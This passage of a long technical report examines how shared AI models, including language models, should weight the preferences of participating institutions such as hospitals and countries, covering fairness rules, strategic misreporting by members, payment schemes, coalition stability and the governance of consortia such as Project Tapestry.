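| | Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Srewa and colleagues report that the adaptive rule raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging, from 0.359 to 0.461 for Gemma's ranking of answers across countries. Plain averaging did unusually badly there. Gemma's worst country scored 0.434 before any training, so the adaptive rule improved on the untrained model by only 6%. In the other rows, the worst-served group gained between 2% and 22% over plain averaging.

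The adaptive rule did not always score best. On ranking answers for US groups, the minimum rule gave the worst-served group a higher score with Llama and Qwen, and plain averaging gave a higher average score with Gemma. On predicting shares for US groups, the minimum rule had a higher average with Qwen, 0.823 compared with 0.780 for the adaptive rule. Many of these gaps are small, and the figures have no error bars.

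The minimum rule is designed to raise the lowest score, but it often produced a lower one than the adaptive weights did. One likely reason is that it takes the lowest score for each question separately. A country that is happy with most answers can determine the reward on the few it dislikes, so the rule does not consistently help the country with the lowest overall score. The adaptive weights instead follow each country's record across many questions.

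A more serious limit on applying these results to real institutions is that no country scored any answers itself. The scores came from Srewa and colleagues' PluralLLM, the preference predictor described earlier, which predicts the rest of a country's survey answers from a few of them. The researchers needed it because each country had answered only some of the questions. They also used its predictions as the target when testing the finished models. If the predictions for a country are wrong, training can fit the model to the wrong preferences, and the model will still score well on the test. The rule might also give extra weight to a country that only appears to be badly served.

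Survey questions also make compromise easy. A model that predicts shares can report that 60% of people choose one answer and 40% another, and come fairly close to every country's results. But a doctor who asks whether to continue treatment needs a recommendation. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the international survey data may make agreement between groups relatively easy, and call for tests on preferences that conflict more.

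### Re-weighting across hospitals

Evidence from hospitals concerns diagnosis and prediction, where a model can often improve for one site without getting worse for another. Sharing a model can narrow the gaps in accuracy between sites even without special weights. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) used data from four hospitals to simulate a consortium that trained a model with FedProx, a version of federated averaging that discourages each site's model from moving far from the shared one. Accuracy rose by 8.4 and 9.5 percentage points at the two smallest hospitals, which had 98 and 160 patients, and by 3.8 points at the largest. The standard deviation in accuracy between hospitals fell from 3.2 points to 1.4.

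Size alone does not always predict which site the shared model will serve worst. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) treated five care units as separate sites, with the emergency department supplying most of the records. The shared model did worst on the general medicine unit, which was small and had unusual patients, but did not do badly on cardiology, which was about as small. A scheme that helps every small site would have helped cardiology too, while one based on each site's results would have picked out the medicine unit.

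In a 2026 conference abstract, Zhou reports a trade-off between overall performance and consistency across hospitals, using records from many US hospitals. FedProx had the best overall AUC, 0.933, but also the widest spread between hospitals. A method that groups similar hospitals and lets each group's model differ from the shared one scored 0.903 and nearly removed the advantage of large hospitals. The abstract gives the second method's AUC for the worst-served tenth of hospitals, 0.84, but not FedProx's, so it is unclear whether the second method improved results for those hospitals or only worsened them for the others.

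Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Perspective to Boost Performance Fairness For Medical Federated Learning*, give results for every site. Their method, Fed-LWR, compares each hospital's own model with the plain average of all the models, one layer of the network at a time. If δₖ is the similarity at a given layer, from 0 to 1, hospital k's weight for that layer is

(1 − δₖ) / Σ (1 − δⱼ)

Hospitals whose models differ more from the average get more weight. If two hospitals' models had similarities to the average of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.2 and 0.8, a much milder split than the adaptive rule's 0.05 and 0.95. The researchers tested the method on outlining the prostate at six sites and parts of the retina at four, with scores from 0 to 100.

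| Method | Prostate: average | Prostate: worst site | Retina: average | Retina: worst site |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each site alone | 88.2 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 74.6 |
| Equal weights | 88.8 | 80.7 | 84.6 | 72.7 |
| q-fair | 88.9 | 83.3 | 85.4 | 77.8 |
| FedCE | 91.6 | 89.5 | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| Fed-LWR | 93.2 | 91.9 | 87.2 | 79.4 |

With equal weights, the worst-served site did worse than the weakest site did when each trained alone. All three re-weighting methods improved on this, and Fed-LWR cost the best-served sites less than a point. (FedCE is the contribution-based method from the discussion of volume weights.)

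Helping the worst-served site can leave another site worse off. For the retina, q-fair raised the worst-served site from 72.7 to 80.5, but another site fell from 82.7 to 77.8 and became the new worst.

These gains may not carry over to values. A better model can outline images well at every site, so extra weight for a neglected hospital may just correct poor training. But on the end-of-life scale, a setting between 2 and 8 can only move closer to C by moving away from A.

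### The case for the worst served

Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from an egalitarian rule that the economist Amartya Sen discusses, under which a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off member. For institutions, the argument needs three premises:

1. A benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off.
2. An institution is worse off, in the relevant sense, if the shared model fits its values badly.
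3. Changing the weights can improve that fit at an acceptable cost to others.

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit defended a view like the first premise and distinguished it from valuing equality for its own sake. The training rules differ in the same way. A penalty on variance treats gaps as bad in themselves, so it can favour a model that fits A worse even if nobody else gains. Parfit called the objection to this kind of result the levelling-down objection. Moderate values of q or α give extra importance to the worst served but still count everyone's gains.

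The max-min rule gives absolute priority to the worst-served hospital. Suppose a change would raise C's score from 0.57 to 0.58 and cut the other three hospitals' scores from 0.95 to 0.60. The max-min rule would accept this change, but alpha aggregation would reject it even at α = −10. Someone who accepts the first premise therefore has a reason to shift weight towards C, but not necessarily to ignore the other hospitals.

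The case is stronger for a model than for a committee, because a badly served hospital loses in every similar case.

The second premise is the weak one, because the worst-served institution may not serve the worst-off people. If the hospitals weight by population, the setting is 3.5 and the worst-served institution is A, the research hospital, which is 4.5 points away. Shifting weight to A would take weight from the rural network, yet A's distance from the setting doesn't show that its patients are poor, neglected or in greater need.

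### Whether the scores are comparable

To find the worst-served hospital, the coordinator has to compare one hospital's score with another's. In averaging, adding 0.2 to all of a hospital's scores doesn't change which answer comes out highest, though stretching its scale can, as with the hidden weight in the reward scale. When hospitals with lower scores get more weight, the level of the scores matters too. Suppose two hospitals are equally content, but one gives 0.9 and the other, a harsher grader, gives 0.7. At a temperature of 0.1, the harsher grader gets 88% of the weight.

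Normalising each hospital's scores to the same average would remove the harsh grader's advantage, but it would also hide which hospitals are badly served.

The same problem occurs with ordinary prediction errors, because some sites have noisier data or harder cases. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that if every site must have the same error, no site's error can be lower than the lowest achievable at the hardest site. In their example with two sites, the 2019 max-min method favours the site with noisier data and a harder task, and the other site gets a poor model.

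One solution is to compare sites by their gaps, where a site's gap is the shared model's error there minus the lowest error that a model trained only on that site's data could achieve. Suppose doctors at one hospital disagree so often that no model could match more than 70% of their choices, while at another hospital the limit is 95%. The shared model matches 65% at the first and 75% at the second. The max-min rule would help the first hospital, although the model is only 5 points short of the best possible result there. Comparing gaps would help the second, where the model is 20 points short.

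Erraji and colleagues' algorithm, EAGLE, gives site k the weight

wₖ = 1 + (4λ / (K − 1)) Σ (rₖ − rⱼ)

where rₖ is its gap, the sum covers the other K − 1 sites, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. In tests on images of handwritten characters, it made the gaps more equal with overall performance similar to or better than federated averaging. But a large λ can bring levelling down back. With two sites, gaps of 0.3 and 0, and λ = 1, the weights are 2.2 and −0.2. The negative weight pushes the model away from the site it fits best. The researchers found that beyond some value of λ, further equality no longer helped the worst-served sites and overall performance suffered.

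Measuring the gaps also requires a reliable estimate of each hospital's best result, which is hard to get when a hospital has few records. Another option is Nash bargaining, which Park and colleagues mention in a comparison with work by Zhong and colleagues. It maximises the product of the hospitals' gains above their minimum scores. Multiplying all of one hospital's scores by 2, or adding 0.2 to them, leaves the choice unchanged. The hospitals would still have to agree on each one's minimum.

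### When one member steers the model

The max-min rule gives great influence to the institution furthest from the rest. If C asked for 0 instead of 2, the max-min setting would fall from 5.0 to 4.0, while the average under volume weights would fall by only 0.2. The number of hospitals on the other side makes no difference, so the setting would still be 5.0 if a hundred hospitals wanted 8 and only C wanted 2.

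A supporter of priority can accept part of this, because the rule is meant to protect a member whom the others would outvote, and such a member will often look extreme. Giving C as much weight as a hundred hospitals together is harder to accept. A hospital could also exaggerate its dissatisfaction to gain weight, and even an honest hospital's scores may be unreliable because few doctors supplied them.

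It helps to keep some weight on every member, as the 2026 adaptive rule does, though 5% may be too little to make much difference. A consortium could also raise the temperature, or limit each hospital's weight to a range such as 0.15 to 0.40. Or it could increase a hospital's weight only after its scores have been low for many rounds and on enough cases to rule out noise. All of these measures also delay or reduce help for a hospital that really is badly served.

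### A poor fit is not always a wrong

A model may fit an institution badly because the institution asks for something it should not get. Suppose a hospital wants the model to recommend less treatment for patients with disabilities, whatever their prognosis. The other hospitals refuse, that hospital's score falls, and the adaptive rule gives it more weight. The rule uses only the score, so a justified refusal raises the hospital's weight just as neglect would.

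The hospitals could settle which requests are acceptable before training, and give the worst-served hospital priority only on those requests. They would need a separate procedure for deciding what is acceptable, with its own rule about who votes. That is still better than leaving the question to the weights, because a hospital would know that the others had rejected its request and could argue against the decision.

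Even among acceptable requests, the size of a hospital's complaint may be a poor measure of the harm to patients. C could be 4 points from its preferred setting on questions that seldom change anyone's treatment, while B is 2 points away on questions that often do. The consortium could record how often doctors override the model, how often its advice conflicts with a patient's stated wishes, and what happens to those patients. Scores based on these records would better reflect harm to the people the priority argument is meant to protect.

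## Misreporting, free-riding and leaving

The hospitals supply most of the figures that set their weights, and every scheme gives them some reason to misreport. A hospital can also stop contributing but keep using the model, or leave the consortium.

### What each scheme rewards

| Weights based on | Misreport | Effect | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of data | C declares 30,000 records instead of 10,000 | Setting falls from 6.3 to 5.6 | Roughly how much training a site did, but not whether its records are genuine |
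| People served | A claims 800,000 people instead of 400,000 | Setting rises from 3.5 to 4.1 | The count, against census or insurance records |
| Expertise | B learns the test questions and scores 90% instead of 60% | B's weight rises from 0.08 to 0.33 | The score, if the test uses new patients and a public register of deaths |
| Worst-served hospital (max-min) | B asks for 0 instead of 4 | Setting falls from 5.0 to 4.0 | Almost nothing |

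One vote per institution needs no figures except a list of members, so the main temptation there is to split into several.

Because records stay on site, the coordinator usually has to accept the number of records a site declares. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 sites, with ten taking part in each round and one of them declaring three times its real number of records. Accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the training algorithm. The paper's remedy uses how far a site's parameters moved to estimate how many training steps it ran, and it restored nearly all the lost accuracy. It should catch a hospital that declares records it doesn't have, but it would probably miss one that made thousands of near-copies of its comparisons and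 trained on them, which only an inspection of the records would reveal.

Some hospitals may prefer to contribute too little data. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) points out that competing members may not want to contribute all they have.

**People served.** Outsiders can check fairly easily how many people live in a catchment area. The number who face an end-of-life decision each year is harder to check, because a hospital's own doctors decide what to record as one.

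**Expertise.** *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analyses projects whose members can try to raise the published score instead of real performance. It recommends mixing public and private tests, disclosing less about the scores, and concentrating audits on the members with the most opportunity to manipulate. Privacy protection makes these measures harder to apply because it also hides what members do. A simple safeguard for prognosis is to ask members about patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

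Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that max-min training, which aims to do the best it can for the worst-served member, can reward misreporting. In the four-hospital example, the max-min setting is halfway between the lowest and highest requests. Hospital B wants 4 and gets it by asking for 0. D could get the 6 it wants by asking for 10. The max-min rule does the most for neglected members, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because no register records how satisfied a hospital really is.

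### Exaggerated preferences

Even with correct weights, a hospital can shift the result by exaggerating what it wants. If each hospital has one vote, C could ask for 0 instead of 2 and lower the average from 5.0 to 4.5. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) similarly proves that when sites average numerical estimates, a site that differs enough from the others reduces its own error by magnifying its estimate. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives a real-world example, the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast.

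If all four hospitals exaggerated as far as the scale allows, A and D would ask for 10, B and C would ask for 0, and the average would still be 5.0. The consortium would believe it was split between two extreme camps, and any hospital that went back to answering honestly would move the average away from the value it wants.

### A game with reward models

Sun and colleagues turn this problem into a formal game. Training follows the size-weighted rule described earlier, but a group may lie about its size or its reward model. The trained model θ is the one that maximises

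Σ wᵢ vᵢ(θ) − D(θ)

Here wᵢ is group i's reported size, vᵢ is the average score its reported reward model gives the answers, and D is the penalty for drift from the starting model. Rewards can't be negative. In one version of the game, each group's highest reward is always 1, so a group can't simply multiply all its scores.

Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group that values some answers more than others and gives none of them a reward of zero can always gain by some misreport, whatever the other groups report. The group understates its reward for its least favourite answer, and the trained model then gives that answer less often. The proof assumes that every answer keeps some probability after training. A group whose lowest reward is already zero can't do this, but it can usually gain by misreporting its other rewards. The only group certain to have nothing to gain is one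 that values all answers equally.

Suppose there are two answers, X and Y, and the starting model gives each half the time. Hospital A values X at 1 and Y at 0.5, hospital C values them the other way round, and each reports a size of 1. With the usual penalty at a strength of 1, the trained model gives X with probability

1 / (1 + e^−g), where g = Σ wᵢ × (reward for X − reward for Y)

If both are honest, g is 0 and the model gives X half the time. If A claims that Y is worth nothing to it, g rises to 0.5 and the model gives X 62% of the time. Measured by A's true rewards, the model's value increases from 0.75 to 0.81.

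### Charging for the cost to others

Sun and colleagues remove the incentive to misreport by charging each group for the loss it causes the others. They adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory. The coordinator calculates the others' total reward minus the penalty, once for a model trained without A and once for the model trained with A, and A pays the difference. In the example, this total is 0.781 without A and 0.750 with an honest A, so an honest A pays 0.031.

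| A's reported reward for Y | Chance that the model gives X | Value to A | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 (true) | 50% | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.781 | 0.070 | 0.711 |
| 0 | 62% | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

A still gets a model it prefers by exaggerating, but its charge rises faster than the model's value to it. Doubling its reported size would give the same result as the last row.

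This works in general because A's value minus its charge equals the total that training is meant to maximise, calculated with A's true rewards, minus an amount that A's report cannot change. A therefore does best when training maximises that total, which it can ensure by reporting truthfully. For the most common penalties, any other payment rule that makes truthful reporting a group's best choice differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's report.

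Calculating the charges exactly takes an extra training run for every group. Sun and colleagues suggest either stopping the extra runs early or using models saved during the main run. Using saved models adds almost no computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Small errors do limited harm. If the reward model used in training is never off by more than ε, a group of size w gains at most 2wε by misreporting. A bigger limitation is that the payments depend on the objective being a sum, so they do not carry over to the max-min rule, where groups are most tempted to feign dissatisfaction.

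The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter language model and two pairs of goals, harmlessness against humour and the faithfulness of a summary against its quality. One group either inflated its size or exaggerated the difference between its rewards and the other group's. Both tactics got that group a model it preferred, but with the charges included, honest reporting was the most profitable option in every case. The groups were reward models with invented sizes, and the researchers chose the best of a set of ready-made mixtures instead of training a new model for each report. The tests therefore confirm that the arithmetic works on real reward scores, but they don't show how the managers of an institution such as a hospital would respond to being charged.

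### Why payments favour rich institutions

The proof assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to every group. If A is a rich hospital and money matters only half as much to it, the charges in the table count for half. A then ends up with 0.735 if it is honest and 0.750 if it claims that Y is worth nothing, so it gains by overstating its preferences. If A is poor and money matters twice as much to it, it ends up with 0.688 if it is honest and 0.704 if it exaggerates Y's value to 0.75, so it gains by understating its preferences.

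A consortium could scale each hospital's charges to its budget, which auditors can check. That would reduce the distortion, but it wouldn't answer the more basic objection that a hospital's money should not affect how another hospital's patients die. Such charges are much easier to accept between firms choosing the tone of a customer-service model.

### Honesty without payments

On a single scale, taking the median makes exaggeration useless. If C wants 2 and the median is higher, asking for 0 changes nothing, and asking for more than the median could only move the result further from what C wants. Under volume weights, though, the median is A's preference, so nobody gains by misreporting because only A's answer affects the result.

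Preventing misreporting is much harder when there are several possible answers and no restriction on preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a classic voting theorem to show that a rule under which honesty is always best must either follow one fixed member or choose between two fixed answers. In the worst case, such a rule gives k members only 1/k of the total welfare they could have had, which is a quarter for four hospitals. Ignoring misreporting can be even worse. Under one existing method, a single member could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating its interest in a feature that nobody cares about.

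Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate honesty. Their method estimates how much each member values each feature of an answer and takes the median for each feature separately. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable estimates that still fit the data. A member's potential gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per member. The method also assumes that a model can raise or lower each feature independently. Part of its welfare loss shrinks only as the number of members grows, so the guarantee is weak for a consortium of four.

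Wojtowicz and colleagues instead give up information about how strongly members feel. Members vote separately on each question the model will face, and each vote records only which of two answers a member prefers, so exaggeration has no effect. The drawback is that three hospitals with a slight preference can outvote one for which the question matters enormously. Choosing a member at random and following its preferences also makes honesty the best policy. They show that every method that makes honesty the best policy amounts to giving each member a menu of possible models, which depends only on the others' reports, and then using that member's favourite.

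A consortium can reward accuracy directly if it eventually learns the truth. Hao and Duan study a navigation service that asks drivers about traffic, later checks their answers against road sensors, and raises the weights of those who were right. They prove that drivers then do best by reporting honestly, and that the service's average shortfall, compared with always following the most accurate driver, shrinks towards zero. Using the median report also keeps drivers honest, but its shortfall never disappears because it never gives the most accurate driver full credit. Adjusting weights in this way would suit the hospitals' survival predictions but not their preferred settings, which nobody can check.

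### When a subgroup would do better alone

A coalition is stable if no subgroup could leave, train its own model and make all the subgroup's members better off. If the four hospitals care only about how closely the model matches their values, their coalition is unstable. With one vote each, the setting is 5.0. A and D could leave together and choose 6.5, which would put A 1.5 points from its preferred setting instead of 3, and D half a point away instead of 1. B and C could also both gain by leaving together and choosing 3.5. Each hospital would get an even better fit by training a model alone, so only the benefits of shared data and shared costs can hold the group together.

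We need to ask whether groups of hospitals would want to leave together, as well as whether each hospital would want to leave alone. *Model-sharing Games* (2020) gives an example in which no single member gains by moving, but several would gain by moving together.

Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, prove that a stable shared model exists under fairly general conditions, but they use a weaker definition. A subgroup S of n members has grounds to leave only if some other model θ′ satisfies

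(|S| / n) × uᵢ(θ′) ≥ uᵢ(θ)

for every member i of S, with a strict inequality for at least one. Here θ is the shared model and uᵢ is member i's utility. A pair of hospitals out of four would have to at least double their utility, and a single hospital would have to quadruple it.

Suppose each hospital's utility is 10 minus its distance from the setting. At a setting of 5.0, A has a utility of 7. Alone it would have 10, but the definition compares 7 with only a quarter of 10, or 2.5, so the consortium counts as stable even though A's director might well leave. The definition does guarantee every member at least 1/n of the best utility it could get from any model.

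CoreFed maximises the product of the members' utilities, which in effect weights each member's update by the inverse of its utility, 1/uᵢ. The resulting model is stable for linear and logistic regression, but for neural networks the stability is only approximate and local. CoreFed also allows unequal weights, and a member with a weight of 0.10 is then guaranteed a tenth of its best utility.

CoreFed is also meant to avoid the max-min rule's bias towards sites with noisy data. Suppose one model has errors of 1, 1 and 1,000 at three sites, and another has errors of 10, 10 and 900. Both the max-min rule and a plain average favour the second model. The third site's data are so noisy that no model serves it well, and the other two sites have good reason to leave. In a test with noise added at two of three simulated sites, CoreFed raised the lowest utility to 1.95, from 1.42 under federated averaging,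 and lowered the other sites' utility by at most 0.03. The test compared CoreFed only with federated averaging, so it doesn't show whether a subgroup could have done better alone. A hospital could still increase its weight by understating its utility.

Members may also have several coalitions to choose from. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, calls an arrangement Nash stable if no member would gain by moving to another coalition or working alone. It is individually stable if every such move that would benefit a member would harm someone in the coalition it wants to join, who could then refuse it. When each coalition's surplus was split equally, three of five test runs on image data had no Nash-stable arrangement. Hasan's alternative sets an amount for each pair of members and credits it to both whenever they are in the same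 coalition. A Nash-stable arrangement then always exists, though it may be far from the best one if the coordinator keeps much of the surplus.

### Who gains from joining

The best evidence on real hospitals comes from Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models*. They collected 14 public datasets from ten countries and used twelve to predict which men with suspected prostate cancer needed a biopsy. Each hospital could train alone, join federated training, or free-ride by using the others' model without contributing.

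On average the choice hardly mattered, with an AUC of 0.840 for hospitals that trained alone, 0.842 for those that joined and 0.839 for free-riders. But results varied clearly with size. The three largest sites, with about 770 to 1,640 patients, did significantly worse with the shared model than with their own. The smallest, with roughly 200 patients or fewer, gained hardly anything by joining rather than free-riding. Joining became noticeably better than free-riding at about 250 records, but by then a hospital's own model was better than either, so joining might never be the best option for a hospital's own patients.

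Free-riders depend on what the large hospitals contribute, so if those hospitals leave, the shared model gets worse for everyone who relies on it. Kazlouski and colleagues suggest that a few large hospitals could maintain a shared model alongside their own and offer it to small ones, free or for a fee. They are also less critical of free-riders than is usual, since a small hospital may have no other way to get a good model.

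The threshold of 250 records probably doesn't apply to language models. The biopsy model had only eight coefficients and an intercept, so a few hundred patients were enough to train it. A language model has billions of parameters, and even a large hospital may need help training one. The study was also a simulation and covered only one disease. But the pattern fits the theory in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, where Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) prove that, in their simple model, total error is lowest when the smallest sites are grouped first and larger ones are added until the next would do better alone.

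When institutions pool values, a free-rider also gives up its influence on the result. Under volume weights, D would lose almost nothing by withholding its records, because the setting would still be 6.3. C would lose more, because without its records the setting would rise to 6.8, even further from the 2 it wants. Heavy weights for large contributors therefore give the smallest members little reason to contribute.

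### Whether the threat to leave earns extra weight

Suppose the consortium weights hospitals by people served, which puts the setting at 3.5. Hospital A says it will leave unless the setting is at least 5.0. To meet that demand, the others would have to raise A's weight from 0.13 to about 0.42. They might accept if A's records make the model much better at medicine, but that wouldn't justify the extra weight.

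Bargaining gives the most weight to the members that depend least on the shared model, because what a hospital can get without a deal depends on its funding and size. A can manage without a deal because it has 60,000 records and a research budget, while C needs the model most and so has the least bargaining power. This is true even though everyone who accepts the deal prefers it to having no deal, which is the usual defence of bargaining.

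A threat to leave can still have a moral basis. If the shared model would treat A's patients worse than A's own model does, A's duty to those patients means the others shouldn't expect it to stay. This is a good argument for guaranteeing that no member does worse than it would alone, even though such a guarantee works like extra weight, but it doesn't justify anything more. If A would already be better off inside the consortium and threatens to leave only to get more, the others have a practical reason to give way but no moral one.

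Even the guarantee need not take the form of weight, if A can keep its own setting for its own patients.

Hospitals can bluff about leaving, just as they can pad their records. If A claims that its own model works better for its patients than the shared one, the others can test this by comparing the two models on those patients, as Kazlouski and colleagues did for each of their sites. The consortium has no such test for A's claim about how bad a values setting of 3.5 would be.

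## How actual consortia share out control

The four hospitals could agree on every weight and still disagree about who controls the model, because control also depends on who chooses the weights and who runs the server that applies them. An institution can have one of these powers without the others. Hospital D has a weight of only 0.05 when hospitals are weighted by volume of data, but it would have far more control if it also ran the server.

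### What the coordinator can decide

Barbereau and colleagues consulted 15 experts from health, finance and energy about who should run federated learning projects. The coordinator controls the aggregation rule and the update schedule, handles security and privacy, and may also have a say over who owns the finished model and who can sell it. These decisions can change how accurate or biased the model is, even if every institution's agreed weight stays the same.

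The schedule alone can shift influence. Suppose the hospitals have equal weights, but the coordinator sets a deadline that C's slower computers miss every other round. The average is 5.0 when C takes part and 6.0 when it doesn't. If the model moves all the way to the new average each time, its setting averages 5.5 over many rounds. C's average weight is then 0.125, half its agreed weight.

Barbereau and colleagues observe that whoever initiates a project largely defines its governance structure, and that members with more data or a dominant market position can exploit that advantage in negotiations. When institutions pool values, joining late is a weak reason for having less control, because a fifth hospital's view of end-of-life care matters as much to its patients as the first hospital's does to its own. Founders may still argue that latecomers deserve less, since a model's accuracy levels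 off as more sites join and each new site adds little.

Barbereau and colleagues found two forms of real project in published research. In the in-house form, one company runs the server and owns the model, as Google does with the keyboard software it trains on users' phones. In a consortium, independent organisations share decisions and ownership. Barbereau and colleagues expect other forms to emerge, including joint ventures that sell the model and arrangements in which an outside body runs the server. For example, a financial regulator could oversee training for banks that want to detect fraud, because it has no commercial interest in the result. A neutral party would be harder to find for end-of-life care. A health ministry makes no profit from the model, but it pays for intensive care and may have its own view of how much to provide.

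In some designs, the sites exchange updates directly instead of through a central server, partly to stop sites with large datasets from dominating. But the sites still need a rule for combining the updates, so whoever writes the protocol chooses the weights.

### Hospitals and drug companies

The largest hospital example is a federation that trained a model to outline brain tumours, using scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Sarthak Pati and colleagues reported the results in 2022. Barbereau and colleagues classify the federation as a consortium but also cite it as a case in which members could trust a single party, such as a university or non-profit, to coordinate. Both descriptions can be true, since members can share ownership and leave the daily work to one of them.

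In the tumour project, governance meant defining the problem and coordinating the sites, neither of which requires dividing up votes. How votes are divided matters less for tumours than it would for values, because hospitals that agree on how to mark a tumour all want the same thing from the model. Even so, the people who define the problem decide which tissue counts as tumour before any site has a weight. For end-of-life care, the equivalent step would be deciding what the 0-to-10 scale measures and which cases to compare.

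In MELLODDY, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022, ten competing drug companies trained a neural network together to predict how chemical compounds behave in laboratory tests. They shared the main body of the network, but each company kept private final layers for its own tests, so the companies did not have to agree on what the model was for or accept each other's goals. The weight given to each company still affected what the shared part learned.

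### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry applies a similar division to countries. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), the project aims to build a shared base model that rivals the best commercial ones, from which each partner can make a version it owns and controls.

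In a reference document published in May, the AI Alliance (2026) calls the method "consortium training". It resembles federated averaging, but the members are a few dozen national laboratories, research institutions and similar bodies with large computers, not millions of phones. Each member trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps, then sends a central coordinator the difference between its version and the shared one. The Alliance contrasts the method with ordinary federated learning, in which the sites have no say over the design. *Consortium Training*, a set of June slides by Wampler (2026), who helps lead the project's architecture work, also shows one central node for training and coordination, surrounded by tens of "sovereign nodes".

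Project Tapestry still has a coordinator, and its organisers worry about the power this creates. They call their safeguard "anti-capture". The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a planning workshop in Paris where Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic argued that no member should lose access because somebody else changed strategy, and that the architecture should guarantee this rather than promises. A member that keeps its data, its computers and its own version of the model can carry on if the consortium breaks up. This protects the member's independence but doesn't give it any particular share of control over the shared base model.

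#### The first run

On 1 September 2026, the project completed its first training runs across countries. Four sites took part. The partners included BharatGen, an Indian national AI programme, and Monash University in Australia, with others in Sydney and Virginia. They exchanged only model parameters, and all the training data stayed where it was.

With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. Members therefore have reason to disagree about how often to merge, since a site with a slow connection may prefer fewer merges even if that makes the shared model worse.

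The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, and it finished processing its data after merging only a couple of its partner's updates. The AI Alliance concludes that differences in hardware determine how much the sites learn from each other. A partner's formal weight hardly matters if its updates arrive too late to be useful. Hospital C's missed deadlines had a similar effect, but here no coordinator has to set a deadline.

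The sites could also keep training when a partner dropped out, using the last update they had received. No site waited for another beyond a set limit. This keeps a slow or absent member from holding up the others, but they carry on without its latest input.

The published summary of findings gives no rule for weighting the sites' updates. Software from Flower Labs, a consortium member, weights sites by their number of examples by default, but the September runs may have used a different rule.

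#### Plans for the weights

Documents from before the runs show that how to weight contributions was still an open question. The AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* lists it among the problems to solve: "How are contributions weighted without creating a governance capture vector?" The rule must not let any member take control. The list also includes how often members should contribute updates and who should decide.

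The AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* describes a policy that sets a minimum quality for each update and limits any one participant's influence. The coordinator applies both rules before it changes the shared base. The prototype uses a tiny model for demonstrations, and its documentation says that it is not a finished system of governance.

A limit on influence works only if there are enough members. Two sites cannot both have less than half the weight, so a two-site run can test only whether the code works. The next milestone, planned for September to November 2026, was to move from two sites to many.

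The minimum quality requirement can exclude members because their values differ. If the coordinator tests each update against the current shared model's answers, a member with an unusual view will appear to have submitted poor work. Suppose the hospitals' model is at 6.3 and the coordinator rejects any update favouring a setting more than 4 points away. C, which wants 2, is then shut out, and the volume-weighted average of the other three is 6.8. This moves the model further from C, so C will fail the next test by a wider margin. The coordinator can avoid this by checking only for faults that every member recognises, such as corrupted files or worse grammar.

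At the workshop, Wampler described other controls, including a record of every contribution, the power to reverse individual updates, and review rights like those of the maintainers of open-source software. A reviewer who rejects a member's update sets that member's weight to zero for the round, so the right to review can matter more than the weights. Reversing an update later is less complete than rejecting it, because by then the other members have trained on a model that contained it, and their own updates may carry some of its effects.

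#### Who will decide

The AI Alliance's *Work Groups* divides these questions among several teams. The base-model group handles aggregation, and a governance group handles decision rights, credit for contributions and safeguards against capture. Another group sets the tests a model must pass before release. Control of these tests is a further source of power, because members with a large share of the weight gain little if a model they like fails. The Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, a technical site for contributors, describes the groups as provisional.

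Tapestry plans to sit within the AI Alliance's existing non-profit structure. The Alliance has two legal entities, each with its own board, and a steering committee that advises on strategy. Project leaders make the daily decisions. The Alliance's general policy for its own projects requires openness about how decisions are made and says the community should drive them, but it does not specify how many votes each contributor has. Tapestry's roadmap schedules an initial governance structure and a legal entity for the stage that began in September 2026, with a first small base model due by the end of the year. Larger training runs depend on funding, computing power and data. If members have to commit these before they agree on a voting rule, the largest contributors will be in a strong position to write it.

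### What local versions can and cannot settle

Tapestry mainly handles disagreements about values by keeping them out of the shared base model. In its launch announcement, *Project Tapestry* (2026), the AI Alliance tells members that they can train their own versions on local values, for example with human feedback, and that these choices "never leak into the shared global base". If local training works well, the weights given to institutions in the base matter much less.

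Suppose the shared setting is 6.3. Each hospital then trains its own version, which closes a fixed share of the gap between 6.3 and the setting that hospital wants.

| Share of the gap closed | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance | D's distance |
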